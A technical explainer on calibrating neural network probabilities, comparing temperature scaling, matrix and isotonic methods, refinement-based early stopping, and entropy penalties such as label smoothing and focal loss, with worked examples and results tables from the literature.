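Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80 and is right 90% of the time. Its log loss is 0.36, which is below the entropy of its predictions, 0.50, so the network is underconfident. The best temperature, T = 0.63, raises every confidence to 0.90 and brings both log loss and entropy to 0.33.

The ImageNet vision transformer that Chidambaram and Ge used to demonstrate mean replacement was also underconfident, so temperature scaling made its outputs more peaked and lowered its log loss. Higher confidence increased the loss on wrong predictions, but 85% of the predictions were right, and the total reduction in loss on those was larger. Requiring T to be at least 1, which protects against a held-out set without mistakes, would have prevented this correction.

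### What one temperature does to model C

Model C's confidences of 0.99 on easy inputs (95% right) and 0.90 on hard ones (55% right) correspond to logits of ±2.30 and ±1.10. The mean logit of the true class is 1.09, but it would be 1.57 if C's probabilities were correct. A temperature of about 2.4 brings the second number down to 1.09:

| Version | Confidence on easy inputs | Confidence on hard inputs | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
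| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.195 | 0.667 | 0.210 |
| C with T = 2.4 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.121 | 0.491 | 0.164 |
| Ideal correction (model B) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.443 | 0.148 |

Log loss falls by 0.176, which is 79% of the reduction an ideal correction would achieve. ECE falls much less, from 0.195 to 0.121. Predictions on the easy inputs are now underconfident by 0.08, and those on the hard inputs are still overconfident by 0.16.

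The partial correction may still be enough for some decisions. In the earlier example, acting made sense only above a probability of 0.8. The corrected model assigns the easy inputs a confidence above 0.8 and the hard ones a confidence below it, so its user gains 375, as much as a user of B, instead of losing 250. If the threshold were 0.9, the user would never act, even though the easy predictions are right 95% of the time.

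In a two-class model, the right temperature at a given confidence level is the stated log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divided by the log odds that match the observed accuracy. This is 4.60 / 2.94, or about 1.6, for the easy inputs and 2.20 / 0.20, or 11, for the hard inputs. A single T corrects the model perfectly only if this ratio is the same at every confidence level. The fitted value of 2.4 is a compromise, and it is much closer to 1.6 because T has more effect on large logits.

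Changing the way T is chosen doesn't help either. Mattei and Loureiro describe a method from Clarté and colleagues that chooses T so that mean confidence equals accuracy, instead of minimising log loss. For C, this gives a T of about 3.0, confidences of 0.82 and 0.68, and an ECE of 0.126, slightly higher than before.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* proves that a temperature perfectly corrects a linear classifier's confidence on one simple kind of data. The data has two equally common classes, whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread and with centres symmetric around zero. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that if the spreads differ, the ideal correction also needs the square of the logit, so even textbook data can require more than one parameter.

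### Richer corrections and the data they need

Extra parameters help only if they can correct the kind of error the model makes. C makes the same mistakes on both classes, so vector or matrix scaling would learn the equivalent of a single temperature and would not fix the problem. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve, could fix it. The curve would map C's predicted probabilities for the first class, 0.01, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99, to 0.05, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95, which turns C into B.

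The temperature can also vary by input. Mattei and Loureiro cite several methods that use a second neural network to compute it. Ideally, this network would output 1.6 for C's easy inputs and 11 for the hard ones. The predicted classes stay the same because each input's logits are still all divided by the same positive number. But the second network has its own weights to fit, so it can overfit a small held-out set, as matrix scaling does.

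A single temperature needs little data. If C's T came from 1,000 held-out examples, chance would typically move it by about 0.12 in either direction, and with 100 examples by about 0.4. The needs of the other methods grow with the number of classes, K. The table shows the average improvements in *CalArena*, multiplied by 100, with negative numbers where the correction made things worse:

| Method | Values to fit | Brier score, 20 image experiments | ECE, 20 image experiments | Brier score, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet |
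| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0.32 | 3.20 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 4.06 | 8.58 | 0.42 | 3.84 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 4.83 | 8.52 | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | −10.12 | −4.21 | – | – |
| Structured matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | 5.17 | 8.87 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | one curve per class | 4.16 | 7.28 | −1.46 | 0.80 |
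| Histogram binning, equally filled bins | about 10 per class | −5.10 | 6.69 | −65.06 | 2.84 |

Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, yet it came first on the 20 image experiments where the ordinary version came last. It starts by fitting a temperature, then adds a multiplier and an offset for each class and terms that link pairs of classes, with a penalty on the size of each addition. The penalty grows with the number of classes and shrinks as the held-out set grows, so with little data the method stays close to temperature scaling. It also raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, whereas temperature scaling can't raise accuracy. Miscalibration is therefore not quite as simple as Guo and colleagues thought, although a single temperature achieved about four fifths of the best method's improvement in Brier score.

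On ImageNet, matrix methods would have about a million parameters, and Berta and colleagues left them out as too slow. Ensemble temperature scaling did best of the methods they tested there. It averages the temperature-scaled output with the original output and a uniform distribution.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning split a problem with many classes into two-class problems, one for each class against the rest, and rescale the results to sum to one. In the ImageNet experiments of Guo and colleagues, the 25,000 held-out photographs included only about 25 examples of each class.

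The last row of the table is another reason not to judge a method by ECE alone. Histogram binning with equally filled bins improved ECE on ImageNet by 2.8 points but reduced accuracy by 74 points. With ten bins, the top bin for each class contains a tenth of all photographs, and they all get the same probability of about 1% for that class. A typical photograph is in the top bin for around 100 classes, so its probabilities no longer show which class is most likely.

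A temperature is a sensible default. With a few thousand held-out examples and a moderate number of classes, structured matrix scaling is also worth trying. The choice between them should depend on their log loss or Brier score on a third set of examples.

### Refine, then calibrate

If correcting confidence with a temperature after training takes little computation, there is less reason to stop training when the network becomes overconfident. Engineers often keep the version of a network with the lowest log loss on validation data. Suppose A and C are versions of the same network saved at different times, with log losses of 0.562 and 0.667. This rule keeps A. After temperature scaling, A still has a log loss of 0.562 because it was already calibrated, but C's falls to 0.491, which makes C the better version to keep.

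*Rethinking Early Stopping* would also keep C, because it selects for low refinement error, the loss left after ideal recalibration. The ideal recalibration is unknown for a real network, so the method fits a temperature after every epoch and uses the remaining validation loss to estimate the refinement error. For C, this estimate is 0.491, above the true value of 0.443, because a temperature can't correct C completely. A more flexible correction could come closer, but it could also overfit the validation set and make the estimate too low.

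The experiments trained two convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, ten times each on three image collections, one of which (SVHN) consists of photographs of house numbers. Each run lasted 300 epochs and kept 10% of the training images for validation. All the results below are for test images after temperature scaling:

| Network and dataset | Log loss, chosen by log loss | Log loss, chosen by refinement | Accuracy, chosen by log loss | Accuracy, chosen by refinement |
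| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Log loss improved by about 2 to 4% on the CIFAR datasets and negligibly on SVHN. Choosing by validation accuracy, which also ignores calibration, gave a higher log loss than choosing by refinement in all six cases. The Brier score did about as well as refinement on CIFAR-10 and needs no fitting after each epoch, but on CIFAR-100 it was hardly better than log loss.

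Another set of experiments covered 196 tabular datasets and three kinds of model, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Choosing by refinement helped on most of the datasets with at least 10,000 examples, 1,600 of which were used for validation. Results on smaller datasets were too noisy to show a clear advantage.

Refinement sometimes deteriorates before calibration does. *Rethinking Early Stopping* also analyses logistic regression with many features, varying the strength of a penalty on large weights instead of the length of training. As the penalty weakens, calibration error reaches its minimum first if most features are about equally informative, much as it does in image networks. Refinement error reaches its minimum first if there are a few good features among many poor ones. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowers the final loss in both cases, by 2% in one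 worked example and by up to 25% where the two minima are far apart.

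## Penalising low-entropy outputs during training

Temperature scaling corrects overly peaked outputs after training. Engineers can also discourage them during training by adding a term to the loss that grows as an output becomes more peaked. This penalty acts on training examples, which the network mostly gets right, so whether it improves calibration on new examples depends on how much less accurate the network is on them.

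### The confidence penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the output's entropy H from the log loss:

loss = −log p_true − λH

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. A peaked output has low entropy, which increases the loss. Entropy bonuses were already common in reinforcement learning, where they encourage exploration.

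The effect on each logit is easy to compute. If z_i is the logit of class i and p_i its probability, then

∂H/∂z_i = p_i (−log p_i − H)

The bracket is −log p_i minus its average over the classes, H. It is negative for the most probable class, so the penalty lowers that class's logit. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the rates are −0.28, 0.14 and 0.14.

If the photograph shows a cat and λ is 1, log loss pushes the cat's logit up with a force of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 and the penalty pushes it down with a force of 0.28, so the logit rises. Once the logits have doubled to 4, 2 and 0, the upward force is only 0.13 and the downward force is 0.26, so the cat's logit falls, whereas under log loss alone it would keep rising forever.

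Pereyra and colleagues wanted networks to learn quickly at first and to meet resistance only near the end, when overfitting sets in. One way to do this is annealing, which here means starting with a small λ and raising it during training. Another is to penalise an output only if its entropy is below a threshold Γ:

loss = −log p_true + λ max(0, Γ − H)

The paper mistakenly prints a minus sign before λ here, which would reward peaked outputs. With two classes and Γ = 0.2, the penalty affects only outputs with confidence above 0.95. In early experiments the threshold made training converge faster, but it also has to be tuned. The penalty without a threshold did about as well, so Pereyra and colleagues used it for most of their results.

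### Results on six benchmarks

The purpose of the penalty was better generalisation, not better calibration, and the paper contains no calibration measurements. It compares the penalty with label smoothing on six tasks:

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | error | 1.28% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | error | 7.04% | 6.77% | 6.89% |
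| Predicting words (Penn Treebank) | perplexity | 78.4 | 74.7 | 76.6 |
| English–German translation | BLEU (higher is better) | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Speech (TIMIT) | phoneme error | 23.2% | 22.0% | 21.6% |
| Speech (Wall Street Journal) | word error | 14.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |

The baselines already used other forms of regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In translation, the penalty added about 1.3 points of BLEU (a score for overlap with a human translation) to a network without dropout, but nothing to a network with it. The CIFAR-10 gain of 27 images out of 10,000 came from training without data augmentation. With augmentation, the penalty didn't help.

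The Penn Treebank result is the most informative about the probabilities themselves. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per word, so when it fell from 78.4 to 74.7, log loss fell by 0.048. Log loss is a proper score, so the penalised network gave better probabilities to new text. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from resolution.

### The confidence that minimises the penalised loss

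Unlike log loss, the penalised loss has a minimum at finite logits even on a correctly classified training example. Setting its derivative to zero for one labelled example shows that the true class's logit should exceed each of the others by

1 / (λp)

where p is the probability of the true class. With two classes this gap equals ln(p / (1 − p)), so the best p satisfies λp ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1. The solution is about 0.97 for λ = 0.3 and 0.78 for λ = 1.

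The effect of a weak penalty depends on the number of classes. At λ = 0.1, the confidence that minimises the penalised loss is 0.99995 with two classes, 0.9996 with ten and 0.97 with a thousand. Pereyra and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result at λ = 0.1. A penalty this weak still allows almost full confidence on the training images, so it probably did little for calibration.

With unlimited data, the network can't memorise labels and has to match frequencies. Suppose that the true probability of a class is q. The best output p then satisfies

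p + λp(1 − p) ln(p / (1 − p)) = q

If the true probability q is 0.95 and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the penalised loss is lowest when the predicted probability p is 0.934, whereas plain log loss is lowest at 0.95. The penalised loss is therefore not proper. Even with enough data to learn the correct probabilities, it always makes the model underconfident.

The penalty can improve calibration only by offsetting the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. For a two-class network that gets all its training examples right and is equally confident on new ones, the ideal penalty strength λ is about 0.5 if it gets 90% of the new ones right and about 0.9 if it gets 80% right. Nobody knows that accuracy before training, so λ has to be tuned by trial and error on held-out data. *h-calibration* (2025) similarly objects that training methods that raise entropy or discourage confidence have no direct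 theoretical connection to any measure of miscalibration.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

Up to a constant factor, label smoothing with a share ε spread over K classes is the same as adding a Kullback–Leibler divergence to the log loss:

−log p_true + (ε / (1 − ε)) KL(u‖p)

Here u is the uniform distribution and p is the network's output. The confidence penalty uses the same divergence in the other direction, because KL(p‖u) = log K − H and log K doesn't depend on the network. Pereyra and colleagues point out this relationship, but they print the label-smoothing term with a minus sign, which is another slip because the divergence has to be added.

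The direction of the KL divergence matters most for very small probabilities. With two classes, KL(p‖u) can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however peaked the output. KL(u‖p) has no upper limit, and is 1.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 6.2 at 0.999999. Pereyra and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a BMW photograph, for which a good network might give a probability of 0.001 to "Audi" and 0.000000001 to "carrot". Label smoothing pushes the logit for "carrot" up with a gradient of nearly ε/K, however implausible the class is. The confidence penalty's gradient is proportional to the class's probability times a logarithm, so it leaves the logit for "carrot" almost unchanged.

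Focal loss, which came from object detection, multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class:

−(1 − p_true)^γ log p_true

Larger values of γ shrink it faster. Mukhoti and colleagues recommended it for calibration, with γ = 5 when the true class has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. They justified it with an inequality that connects it to the confidence penalty:

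focal loss ≥ log loss − γH

For γ of at least 1, focal loss is no smaller than log loss minus γ times the entropy of the output. This follows from (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp, where p is the probability given to the correct class, and because −p log p for a single class can't exceed the entropy of the whole output. The lower bound is log loss with a confidence penalty of strength γ, so many papers describe focal loss as log loss with an implied entropy bonus. But the bound can be very loose. In a two-class problem with γ = 3 and p = 0.9, it is −0.87, which is uninformative because focal loss is never negative.

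Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, prove that focal loss is equivalent to raising the confidence of the output with a fixed function and then applying a proper loss. Training makes the raised probabilities match the data, so the network's own outputs are underconfident on the training data. This offsets the overconfidence that appears on new data. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) had already proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0, and that a known transformation recovers the true probabilities from the network's outputs.

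All three methods therefore aim at something other than the true probability. The best outputs for a two-class problem with unlimited data are:

| True probability | Confidence penalty, λ = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, λ = 1 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.546 | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.514 |
| 0.95 | 0.934 | 0.746 | 0.905 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.782 | 0.950 | 1 |

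The last row also describes a memorised training set, where the network can predict every label with certainty. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty limit confidence in this case, but focal loss only slows its increase. At γ = 3 and a confidence of 0.9, the gradient of focal loss with respect to the logits is 0.4% of the gradient of log loss. How overconfident a network becomes under focal loss therefore depends on how long it trains.

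Softer outputs need not reduce accuracy much. In an illustration from the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), a two-class network trained with focal loss at γ = 5 was better calibrated than one trained with log loss, and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 83.8% for the log-loss network.

### A general family of penalties

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, place the confidence penalty and label smoothing at the two ends of one scale. Their penalty mixes the uniform distribution u with the output p, in proportions 1 − α and α, and measures how much the entropy of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two separate entropies:

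J_α = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α))

As α approaches 0, this penalty becomes KL(p‖u), the confidence penalty, and as α approaches 1 it becomes KL(u‖p), label smoothing. When the output gives a word zero probability, the penalty is finite for every α below 1 but infinite under label smoothing. The infinite penalty is a drawback for language, where many continuations are impossible.

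They trained translation networks with many combinations of α and strength. These are BLEU scores on test data for transformer networks:

| Training | German–English, news | German–English, talks | French–English, talks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Label smoothing, usual strength (0.1) | 31.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| Label smoothing, tuned | 31.7 | 37.2 | 37.5 |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 31.6 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
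| Best α between the two | 32.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 |

Tuning the strength mattered more than choosing α. A network's average entropy predicted its BLEU score much better than α did, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.25 compared with 0.05. Scores rose with entropy up to a point and then fell. Meister and colleagues recommend the confidence penalty or an intermediate α over label smoothing, partly because a wider range of strengths worked well near α = 0. They think Pereyra and colleagues found label smoothing better for translation only because that study tried few strengths.

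None of this is evidence of better calibration, because a BLEU score depends on the translation that the search picks and can improve while the probabilities get worse. The networks with higher entropy often gave a lower probability to the human translation. When Meister and colleagues drew words at random from the output probabilities instead of searching for the best sentence, BLEU fell from 26.0 in the lowest-entropy group of networks to 1.5 in the highest. The outputs of the highest-entropy group were so flat that most random draws were bad translations.

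Murugesan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Segmentation Networks with Margin-based Label Smoothing*, describe the same group of methods in terms of logits. Take the gap between the largest logit and each of the others, and average over all K classes. From the softmax formula,

KL(u‖p) ≤ average gap ≤ KL(u‖p) + log K

so label smoothing is approximately a penalty on the average gap. The confidence penalty and the entropy term in the focal-loss inequality also favour equal logits. Equal logits carry no information, and Murugesan and colleagues object that these penalties push towards them even when an output is only moderately peaked. Their alternative leaves every gap below a margin m alone:

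log loss + λ Σ max(0, largest logit − z_k − m)

The experiments used λ = 0.1 and margins m of 5, 8 or 10. With two classes and m = 5, the loss is lowest when the confidence on a labelled example is 0.993, and the penalty has no effect below that. The thresholded form of the confidence penalty is similar but sets its limit on entropy instead of on logits.

Their experiments used medical image segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every point of a scan. They measured ECE only in the regions of interest, because the easy background would otherwise dominate:

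| Scans | Log loss | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart | 0.079 | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.113 | 0.061 |
| Brain tissue | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| Brain tumours | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.116 |
| Prostate | 0.411 | 0.306 | 0.280 | 0.247 | 0.232 |

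The confidence penalty reduced ECE on four of the five datasets, and focal loss reduced it on three. Only the margin version reduced it on all five, although it had the lowest ECE on just two. The brain-tissue tests used two patients at a time and the prostate tests seven, so small differences between methods mean little.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared 420 networks trained on eight tasks and tested on images from other places, scanners or populations. Among networks trained from scratch, those with both an entropy penalty of strength 0.1 and label smoothing of 0.05 had the lowest uncorrected ECE on seven of the eight tasks. On two of those seven, their ECE was half that of networks trained with log loss. Neither penalty alone gave such consistent results.

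One would expect this if the penalties work by offsetting overconfidence, because accuracy usually drops more than confidence does on unfamiliar images, leaving more overconfidence to offset. On several tasks, the networks that were best calibrated on shifted images were worse calibrated on ordinary test images, where the same flattening can be too much.

### Penalising only the wrong predictions

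The confidence penalty flattens every output, including the ones that deserve high confidence. Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy on Erroneous Predictions*, restrict it to mistakes. At each training step, their method (MEEP) finds the voxels whose predicted class differs from the expert's label and computes the average entropy H_wrong over those voxels alone. The loss is

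segmentation loss − λH_wrong

Correctly labelled voxels contribute only to the ordinary segmentation loss, which can be log loss or Dice loss, which is based on the Dice score. In a second version, the penalty is KL(u‖p) on the wrong voxels. (The paper writes a minus sign for both versions, but the divergence has to be added.)

Both of their tasks have two classes, so the penalty opposes log loss on correct predictions but reinforces it on mistakes, giving them extra weight. If the true class has a probability of 0.1, for example, raising the entropy means raising that probability towards 0.5, and log loss also raises it. The two versions of the penalty differ most on confident mistakes. When the true class has a probability of 0.01, the push on its logit per unit of λ is 0.05 in the entropy version and 0.49 in the divergence version.

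Penalising only mistakes still lowers confidence where it should, but leaves well-founded confidence nearly intact. Suppose 95% of a group of similar-looking voxels belong to one class. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength 1, the best output for that class is 0.942 if only mistakes are penalised and 0.746 if every voxel is. If the true share is 55%, the best outputs are 0.535 and 0.525.

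The two tasks were outlining white-matter lesions in brain scans (42 patients for training, 3 for tuning and 15 for testing) and outlining the left atrium of the heart (80 scans for training and tuning, and 20 for testing). Larrazabal and colleagues trained each network three times and averaged the results. The table gives ECE multiplied by 1,000 for one architecture, UNet, with standard deviations in brackets. Platt scaling fits a multiplier and an offset to the logit after training.

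| Method | White-matter lesions | Left atrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss | 0.620 (0.400) | 18.4 (16.7) |
| Log loss + entropy penalty on all voxels | 4.100 (0.582) | 15.6 (14.0) |
| Log loss + entropy penalty on wrong voxels | 0.436 (0.301) | 15.2 (13.7) |
| Log loss + divergence penalty on wrong voxels | 0.422 (0.289) | 17.3 (14.8) |
| Focal loss | 0.438 (0.310) | 26.0 (12.7) |
| Log loss, then Platt scaling | 1.631 (0.188) | 16.6 (15.4) |
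| Log loss, then isotonic regression | 1.622 (0.198) | 16.4 (15.5) |

On the lesions, penalising every voxel increased ECE more than sixfold, while penalising only the misclassified ones reduced it by about a third. The formula for the best confidence explains the increase. At the strength of 0.2 used for the penalty on all voxels, it gives a best confidence of 0.9935 when a two-class label is certain. Lesions are small, so nearly every voxel is easy background, where confidence should be close to 1. Underconfidence of up to 0.0065 on all of those voxels would produce an ECE close to the observed 0.0041.

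The comparison is slightly uneven because Larrazabal and colleagues tuned the strength of their penalty but kept the ordinary confidence penalty at 0.2. A weaker ordinary penalty would have done less damage to the background. With Dice loss instead of log loss, penalising every voxel hardly changed the lesion result (0.670 compared with 0.667).

The improvement from 0.620 to 0.422 is also only half the baseline's standard deviation. Since the methods share the same test patients, the difference could be more consistent than the standard deviations suggest, but the paper doesn't report per-patient differences.

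Methods applied after training did as well or better on the heart scans. In the table, isotonic regression has an ECE of 16.4, between the two versions of MEEP. With a second architecture, ResUNet, it reached 11.8, compared with 12.8 and 14.6 for MEEP. On the lesions, both methods made ECE worse, perhaps because there were only three patients to fit them on. But isotonic regression's Brier score was close to MEEP's on the lesions too (5.43 compared with 5.33 for the better version, in units of 0.0001).

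MEEP has a more basic limit in ordinary image classification. Its penalty applies only to wrong predictions, and a large classifier often ends up getting every training image right. The penalty then vanishes just when log loss starts to make the network overconfident. MEEP averages over the wrong predictions only, so each remaining mistake gets more weight as mistakes become rarer, but that doesn't help when none are left. Segmentation suits the method better, because the exact edge of a lesion is ambiguous and some training voxels near it are likely to stay wrong. Larrazabal and colleagues did not test the method on very different scans, such as images of other organs, and say that networks trained with it might be overconfident there.

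### Penalties that vary between examples

*Selective Learning* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) ranks the examples in each training batch by their loss. For a fixed share η of the batch with the highest losses, it ignores the labels for that step and applies a penalty that pulls the outputs towards the uniform distribution. The other examples get ordinary log loss. Because the share is fixed, the method penalises some examples even when every prediction is right. An example that is hard throughout training ends up with a nearly flat output, while the output for an easy one can become as peaked as it would under log loss alone.

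Some of their tests contained examples that were impossible to learn. For CIFAR-8-2, they kept eight classes of CIFAR-10 and gave the images of the other two classes random labels from among the eight, so about 20% of the labels are noise. On the relabelled test images, ECE was 56% with log loss, 71% with the confidence penalty and 10% with their method, dynamic regularisation. CIFAR-80-20 is a similar dataset made from CIFAR-100. These are the results for whole test sets, as ECE in percent:

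| Dataset | Log loss | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Dynamic regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-8-2 | 14.2 | 18.1 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-80-20 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| ImageNetBG | 4.8 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Food101 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 8.7 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

Dynamic regularisation is the only method in the table that beat log loss by a clear margin on all five datasets, though focal loss did better on the food photographs and tissue slides. Dynamic regularisation also had the highest accuracy of the five methods on four of the datasets. Its weak point is η, the share of bad examples, which is known by construction in the CIFAR datasets but is another number to tune in real data.

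Han and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified two-class setting, their method has a lower calibration error than label smoothing. The formulas in the proof imply that both methods are underconfident in that setting, but theirs less so. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the experiments in which their method reduced overconfidence.

The uniform distribution is a crude target, because it is the same for every example. Pereyra and colleagues had suggested trying others. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, use the network's own outputs from earlier in training. They observed that ECE on validation data reaches its minimum early, at epoch 60 of 200 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy improves only a little afterwards. Their method, EUA-Cal, works as follows:

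1. Train with log loss and use validation data to choose the epoch at which to stop.
2. Store a frozen copy of the network at that point, with its output for every training example.
3. For each class, average the features that the frozen copy computes for the training examples, giving more weight to those it classifies confidently. Turn each example's similarity to these class averages into a second set of probabilities.
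4. Train with log loss plus two divergence penalties, one for departing from the early outputs and one for departing from the similarity-based probabilities.

Used alone, the first penalty sets an optimal probability for the true class that depends on the training example, whereas label smoothing sets the same one for every example. If the penalty has weight a and the frozen early copy of the network gave the true class a probability r, the optimum is (1 + ar) / (1 + a). With a = 0.2, this is 0.998 for an example where r was 0.99, and 0.93 for one where r was 0.6.

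Xie and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on images and the language model Llama3-8B, which they fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. ECE is in percent:

| Network and dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss | EUA-Cal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.36 | 3.74 | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.19 | 3.96 | 1.77 | 1.28 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54 | 3.78 | 1.57 | 1.38 |
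| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 17.24 | 15.23 | 12.97 | 3.60 |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 6.54 | 3.83 | 4.34 | 1.67 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 6.42 | 3.16 | 4.49 | 2.19 |

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the log-loss result in all six cases. The comparison also included a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation from Tan and colleagues, which gives confident examples less weight by multiplying the log loss by (1 + p)^(−γ) when the true class's probability p is above one half. Its ECE was close to EUA-Cal's on CIFAR-100, at 1.40%, but worse than plain log loss's on Tiny-ImageNet, at 6.10%.

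The gains depend on taking the frozen copy early enough. With a later copy, which was more accurate but more overconfident, ECE was 2.14% on CIFAR-10 and 6.24% on CIFAR-100. These tables compare EUA-Cal only with methods that change the training, so they don't show whether it would beat a network trained with log loss and then calibrated with temperature scaling.

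## What entropy penalties cost, and when to prefer a temperature

A network trained with an entropy penalty usually has a lower ECE than one trained with plain log loss. But a temperature is quick to fit, so it is more useful to compare the two networks after fitting one to each. Plain log loss then does better in most cases, and the exceptions mostly involve scarce data, noisy labels or inputs that change after training. Penalties can also blur the difference in confidence between right and wrong predictions, and a temperature does little to restore it.

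### Calibration before and after a temperature

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image collections and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts sorted by topic. They compared log loss with label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute logits to the loss. These are average ECEs over five runs, in percent:

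| Dataset | Temperature | Log loss | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | no | 3.03 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| SVHN | yes | 0.72 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 6.43 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 0.95 | 2.54 | 2.71 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 19.53 | 2.27 | 8.07 | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.92 | 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | no | 20.82 | 5.85 | 13.31 | 3.82 |
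| 20 Newsgroups | yes | 3.11 | 5.22 | 2.71 | 3.77 |

Without a temperature, every penalty gives a lower ECE than log loss on all four datasets. With a temperature, log loss has the lowest ECE on three of them, though its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 is far smaller than the variation between runs. The L1 penalty has the lowest ECE on the fourth, 20 Newsgroups.

On CIFAR-10, the fitted temperature was 2.51 for the network trained with log loss and 0.96 for the one trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing had already brought mean confidence close to accuracy, so a single temperature could correct little. The smoothed network was still overconfident on its least confident predictions and underconfident on others.

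Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its ECE on the test data. This makes the penalties look better than they should in the uncorrected rows, but it may make them look worse than they should in the rows with a temperature, because the strength that gives the lowest ECE without a temperature need not be the best one with it. A weaker penalty might have come closer to log loss in those rows.

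Focal loss also lowered accuracy, from 90.5% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. The other two penalties changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### Compressed logits

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss of information about which inputs are hard. Under log loss, an example's logits can keep growing after the network learns it, so examples learned early tend to end with larger logits than those learned late. Label smoothing stops this growth at the same point for every example, however easy it is.

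To check this, they recorded when the network learned each training image, meaning the epoch from which it classified that image correctly until training ended. They then compared the largest logit for each image across images learned at different times. Under log loss, these logits covered a wide range and differed between images learned early and late. Under label smoothing and the L1 penalty, the range was narrow and the groups overlapped almost completely.

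A second experiment fitted the best possible temperature on the test data after every epoch. With label smoothing, the ECE remaining after temperature scaling began to rise around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and it rose earlier and further with stronger smoothing. The paper's explanation is that the network starts to fit the hard examples then, while the penalty holds back the easy ones.

ECE alone can't show that information has been lost, because a model such as A can have none of it and still have an ECE of zero. When Wang and colleagues used histogram binning instead of a temperature, plain log loss had the lowest average ECE on all four datasets, but its lead over the best penalty was only 0.02 to 0.29 percentage points. The logits are therefore better evidence for their account than the ECE table.

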